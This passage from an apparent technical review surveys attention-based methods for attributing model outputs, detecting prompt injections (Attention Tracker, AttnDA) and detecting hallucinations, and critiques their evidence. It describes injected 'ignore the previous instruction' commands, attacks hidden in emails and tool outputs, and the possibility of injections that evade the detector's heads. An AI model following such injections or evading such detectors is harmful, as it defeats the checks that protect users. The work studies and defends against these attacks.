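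Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 in two settings. In the first, which used four datasets, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles or answered questions from supplied texts. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the researchers used AT2 to identify which parts of that reasoning influenced the answer. The two datasets for this setting contained reading problems and opinion questions, respectively. Each of the six datasets supplied 400 test examples.

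The paper plots the scores without listing them. AT2 did better than average attention and gradients on both the top-5 drop and the rank correlation. It roughly matched a method that needs more computation, fitting a new linear model for each response using many ablations. These results held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients fitted on a general dataset worked about as well as those fitted on the task itself, and coefficients fitted on single tokens also worked for sentences.

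Once its coefficients were fitted, AT2 scored a response in less than half the time of a forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights from saved hidden states. The per-response method needs at least 32 forward passes for each response, so AT2 uses less total compute, including fitting, after about 2,000 responses.

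The researchers also used the scores to shorten prompts. In HotpotQA, each question comes with two useful passages and several distracting ones. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the question again. The answers improved more than when they chose passages using average attention or 32 ablations per response. This supports the scores with evidence other than the ablation effects they were trained to predict.

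Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 ignores interactions between sources, so it can't represent cases where either of two sentences is enough on its own. They also note that attention helps produce the whole next-token distribution, not just the chosen token. A model choosing between "cat" and "dog" may attend to text relevant to both, although it writes only one.

The paper's main text describes masking removed tokens in every layer, but an appendix describes setting their attention scores to zero. If these are the scores before the softmax, the tokens would still receive attention, so the two descriptions could refer to different ablations. A large fitted coefficient for a head also doesn't show that the head carries the information. If two heads always attend to the same tokens and only one of them affects the response, assigning the coefficient to either head produces the same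 predictions.

### An influence score for heads

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) ranked heads instead of tokens and tested the ranking by ablation. They studied a 12-layer DeBERTa model that classifies prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a language model ignore its instructions. Their influence score for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$S_h = \Delta_h \times C_h \times a_\ell.$$

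The first factor, $\Delta_h$, is the head's output projected onto the difference between the two class vectors, so a positive value favours "injection". $C_h$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $a_\ell$ is the layer's share among all layers. Both shares use the ALTI distance formula.

Multiplying the factors can give a score of 0 to a head that affects the class score. In the earlier two-head example, the heads write $(0.36, 0.17)$ and $(-0.36, 0.83)$, for a total of $(0, 1)$. The first head's distance from the total is 1.19, more than the total's size of 1, so ALTI gives it a share of 0. If the class direction is $(1, 0)$, removing this head would lower the class score by 0.36, but its influence score is 0.

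For the ablation test, the researchers used about 30,000 prompts labelled by a panel of language models. They found the six strongest heads for correctly detected attacks and the six strongest for correctly accepted benign prompts, then removed each set. They repeated this with heads chosen by projection alone and by share alone. Negative numbers in the table are gains.

| Heads chosen for | Criterion | Detected attacks lost | Accepted benign prompts lost | Fall in F1 |
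|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | full score | 257 | −50 | 0.014 |
| Attacks | projection only | 161 | −32 | 0.009 |
| Attacks | share only | 117 | −8 | 0.007 |
| Benign prompts | full score | 138 | 9 | 0.009 |
| Benign prompts | projection only | 273 | −47 | 0.015 |
| Benign prompts | share only | 130 | 8 | 0.009 |

For attacks, ablating the heads chosen by the full score did more damage than ablating those chosen by either simpler criterion. The effect was still small, since 257 is only about 3% of the attacks the model had detected, judging by the accuracy and F1 figures. For benign prompts, ablating the heads chosen by projection alone did more damage and caused the largest fall in F1 in the table. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that combining the criteria gives the largest degradation.

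The full score also failed to identify heads that mattered much for accepting benign prompts. Removing the six heads that scored highest on those prompts reduced the number of benign prompts accepted by only 9, from more than 20,000, but reduced the number of attacks detected by 138. Some heads, such as head 6 in the last layer, ranked among the strongest for both benign prompts and attacks, so the score didn't separate heads that help accept prompts from heads that help reject them.

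Bouger and colleagues report no ablation of random heads, so we can't tell from the table how much of the damage would come from removing any six heads in the last two layers, where most of the chosen heads are. They also note that projecting the output of earlier layers directly onto the class difference can be misleading, the problem the tuned lens addresses.

### Attention Tracker and prompt injection

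Detectors face a different test, because they have to predict a label and not the effect of an ablation. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, start from the observation that some heads attend less to the original instruction when the data that follows contains an injected one. They call this the distraction effect. Their focus score adds up the attention from the last token of the prompt to the instruction $I$ and averages it over a chosen set of heads $M$:

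$$\text{focus} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{h \in M}\sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{(h)}.$$

A low score suggests an attack. To choose the heads, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 harmless sentences and made attack versions by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction. They kept a head if its attention to the instruction satisfied

$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - 4\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}}.$$

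A head that averages 0.6 on normal prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.2 on attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.05, would qualify. Four standard deviations below the normal average is 0.48, which is higher than 0.40, four standard deviations above the attack average. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of the heads qualified, or roughly three. The paper calls the method training-free because it changes no weights, but choosing the heads requires labelled examples.

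Other descriptions of the method differ from this one. vLLM's first draft on Glassbox says that Attention Tracker uses the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the attention matrix, but the paper contains no such calculation. Ko and colleagues, in their plugin, compare attention on the instruction with attention on the instruction and the user's query together. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that Hung and colleagues' public code also uses a ratio,

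$$\frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(D)},$$

where $A(I)$ and $A(D)$ are the attention on the instruction and on the data.

The two formulas can rank the same prompts differently. Suppose a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the instruction, 0.1 to the data and 0.7 to a sink on one prompt, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 on another. With either formula, a lower score is more suspicious. The published formula scores the prompts 0.2 and 0.3, so the first looks more like an attack. The ratio scores them 0.67 and 0.5, so the second looks more like one. Kawasaki and Lee also found that the code often added a second start token and miscounted the lengths of the instruction and data, so it summed attention over the wrong tokens without raising an error.

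In the original tests on five models, Hung and colleagues distinguished attacks from harmless prompts with a reported AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on a dataset from the company deepset. Two trained detectors scored 0.69 and 0.97 on the first dataset and 0.90 and 0.75 on the second.

The deepset prompts have no instruction, so the researchers added "Say xxxxxx" to each one, the same instruction they had used to choose the heads. Across 14 instructions, the AUROC for a small Qwen2 model ranged from 0.893 to 0.979, and "Say xxxxxx" gave the highest score. The AUROC also depended on the number of heads. For Llama 3 8B on the deepset prompts, it was 0.986 with about three heads, 0.869 with a stricter rule that left about one, and 0.821 with all heads.

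### Longer prompts and different heads

Kawasaki and Lee corrected the code and tested the method on AI agents, where the attack sits inside an email or other data that a tool returns. They also tried a replacement called AttnDA, which uses every head and gives it the weight

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{attack}} + \sigma^2_{\text{normal}}},$$

apart from a small correction that keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero. The table shows average AUROC over the same five models. "Synthetic" means that the researchers set up the detector with artificial sentences like those in the original study, and "own" means that they used a separate part of the dataset being tested.

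| Dataset | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, own | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, whose tasks involve several steps and long tool outputs, Attention Tracker did little better than chance on average. Its AUROC with synthetic sentences ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2 to 0.83 for Gemma 2, so success with one model is weak evidence of success with another. These figures are rough because the dataset had only 51 samples, some of which were used to set up the detector.

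Kawasaki and Lee trace the failure partly to the choice of heads. In Qwen2, nearly all heads attended less to the instruction during attacks in the deepset and LLMail-Inject data, as Attention Tracker assumes. In AgentDojo, 41.7% of heads attended more to it. Attention Tracker discards such heads, but AttnDA can use them. However, for about a quarter of the heads in AgentDojo, the change in attention switched sign too often when the researchers resampled the data, so the results don't identify particular heads.

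Prompt length is another possible cause. The AgentDojo prompts were much longer than the deepset ones, and the focus scores of attacks and harmless prompts largely overlapped. When Hung and colleagues varied the length of the data and kept the instruction fixed, the focus score fell only slightly. Kawasaki and Lee changed length, format and task together, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

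Length can also make a detector look better than it is. In LLMail-Inject, the harmless emails are attack emails from which a language model removed the injection, so they are usually shorter. A head that attends evenly to a 20-token instruction and a 50-token email has a ratio of 0.29. If an injection lengthens the email to 150 tokens, the ratio falls to 0.12, even though the head's attention doesn't depend on the content. Neither study reports the AUROC of length alone, which would show how much of a result length could explain.

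AttnDA transferred somewhat better between datasets than Attention Tracker, with an average AUROC of 0.79 against 0.75. A classifier trained on the last layer's hidden states did very well on some of its training datasets but averaged only 0.58 on other datasets.

### Self-attention and hallucination

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, use the weight each token gives to itself to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements. For a layer with $H$ heads and a text of $m$ tokens, their Attention Score is, up to a constant factor,

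$$\frac{1}{mH}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln \alpha_{jj}^{(h)}.$$

A higher score suggests a hallucination. On passages that people had checked for errors, the AUROC was 0.72 with Llama 2 7B, 0.72 with Vicuna 7B and 0.68 with Llama 3 8B, each at its best layer. The other methods compared had AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.59.

Such a detector is still weak. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the correct passages, it caught 15%, 25% and 16% of the hallucinated ones. If one passage in ten contained a hallucination and the detector caught 15% of those, only a quarter of the passages it flagged would be hallucinated.

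The score also varied greatly from layer to layer. On summaries with a reference text, it reached 0.54 for summaries that Llama 2 7B wrote and 0.58 for those by other models. One might have expected a clearer signal in the model's own text, since Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that a model's internals react to false statements because the model has learned the facts.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues had three models answer questions from six datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers. The Attention Score had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.59 throughout. When they kept a separate value for each head and trained a classifier on the labelled answers, the AUROC rose to between 0.69 and 0.85. The diagonals therefore contained information about errors, but summing them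 with equal weights lost most of it.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of error change the score in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* They wrote correct answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, introduced one fault at a time, and ran the texts through Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the AUROC for all three subjects together, using the best layer for each fault.

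| Change to the correct text | AUROC of the Attention Score |
|---|---|
| Wrong number, with the largest errors | 0.60 |
| "Probably" or "maybe" added | 0.66 |
| Response cut short | 0.83 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | 0.96 |
| Response repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.08 |

The score was much better at detecting irrelevant answers than false ones. Its detection performance for wrong numbers was 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on dates and 0.65 on word counts, but fell to 0.60 when the subjects were mixed. Typical scores varied so much between subjects that this variation hid the smaller difference between right and wrong answers.

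Length may explain two other rows. Self-attention tends to fall as a text grows, and dividing by $m$ doesn't correct for this. For a head that always attends evenly, the score is $-\ln(m!)/m$, or −3.64 for 100 tokens and −4.32 for 200. Truncating a response would therefore raise its score, and repeating the response would lower it, which matches the results of 0.83 and 0.08. Repetition could also lower self-attention by drawing induction heads' attention to the earlier copies.

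Yeats and colleagues removed much of the difference between subjects by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. They changed the number in the answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, computed the score for each copy, and measured how many standard deviations the original's score lay from the copies' average. For the smallest errors, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.89. The control works because the copies share the question and almost all of the text, but it needs six more forward passes and a way to locate the answer.

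### Other attention-based detectors

Binkowski and colleagues' own detector, LapEigvals, combines the attention a token receives with the attention it gives itself. For each head and token $i$ in a text of $T$ tokens, it computes

$$\frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u \ge i}\alpha_{ui} - \alpha_{ii},$$

which is the average attention the token receives from itself and later tokens, minus its self-attention. A classifier then uses the largest of these values from every head. It reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.89 and did best in most comparisons. Performance fell when the researchers trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, especially TruthfulQA, a small dataset with few correct or few incorrect answers, depending on the model. The classifier can't move to a model with a different number of layers or heads at all.

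*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* compares several methods of predicting errors from attention on Llama 3.2 3B. One of them, Lookback Lens, uses how attention is divided between the supplied text and the newly generated text. On school mathematics problems, Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.835 ± 0.017, and the paper's own sink-based classifier had 0.845 ± 0.017. On three other datasets, the sink-based classifier's lead was 0.004 or less. These quite different summaries of attention predicted errors almost equally well, so their success gives little reason to prefer one explanation of the errors over another.

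The paper's figures for the Attention Score are also much higher than Binkowski and colleagues' for the same model. On four datasets shared by both studies, they range from 0.64 to 0.74, compared with 0.52 to 0.59. The detector's performance evidently depends on more than the formula.

### Why a good detector can be a wrong explanation

Sriramanan and colleagues associate higher self-attention scores with hallucination. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the same score in the opposite way, treating strong self-attention as a sign that the model is building coherently on its earlier reasoning and weak self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination. Either version can work as a detector if a researcher uses labelled examples to choose the layer, threshold and direction, regardless of what self-attention does inside the model.

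Attention Tracker makes a stronger claim, that models obey injected instructions because the important heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. Hung and colleagues base this on the finding that attacks with higher success rates left less total attention on the original instruction. But the strongest attack combined techniques from several others and so contained more text, which could itself have reduced that attention. The researchers also didn't change the heads' attention to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

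The same results could also occur if the chosen heads respond to any command near the end of a prompt, while different heads cause the model to follow it. Attention in the chosen heads would then detect attacks perfectly, but altering it would not stop the model from following the command. An attacker might also write an injection that did not change attention in those heads but still controlled the model.

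To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could take prompts where an attack succeeds, block either the chosen heads or random heads in the same layers from attending to the injected text, and compare how often the model returns to its original task in each case. The test also needs labels for whether the model followed each injected instruction. The detection datasets label only whether an attack is present, so a head can score well by reacting to attacks that fail.

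A head can also be essential to the mechanism but useless for detecting attacks. Suppose a head copies information from the instruction on every prompt, with or without an attack. Removing it could stop the model from following any instruction, but its attention would be the same on both kinds of prompt, so as a detector it would have an AUROC of 0.5.
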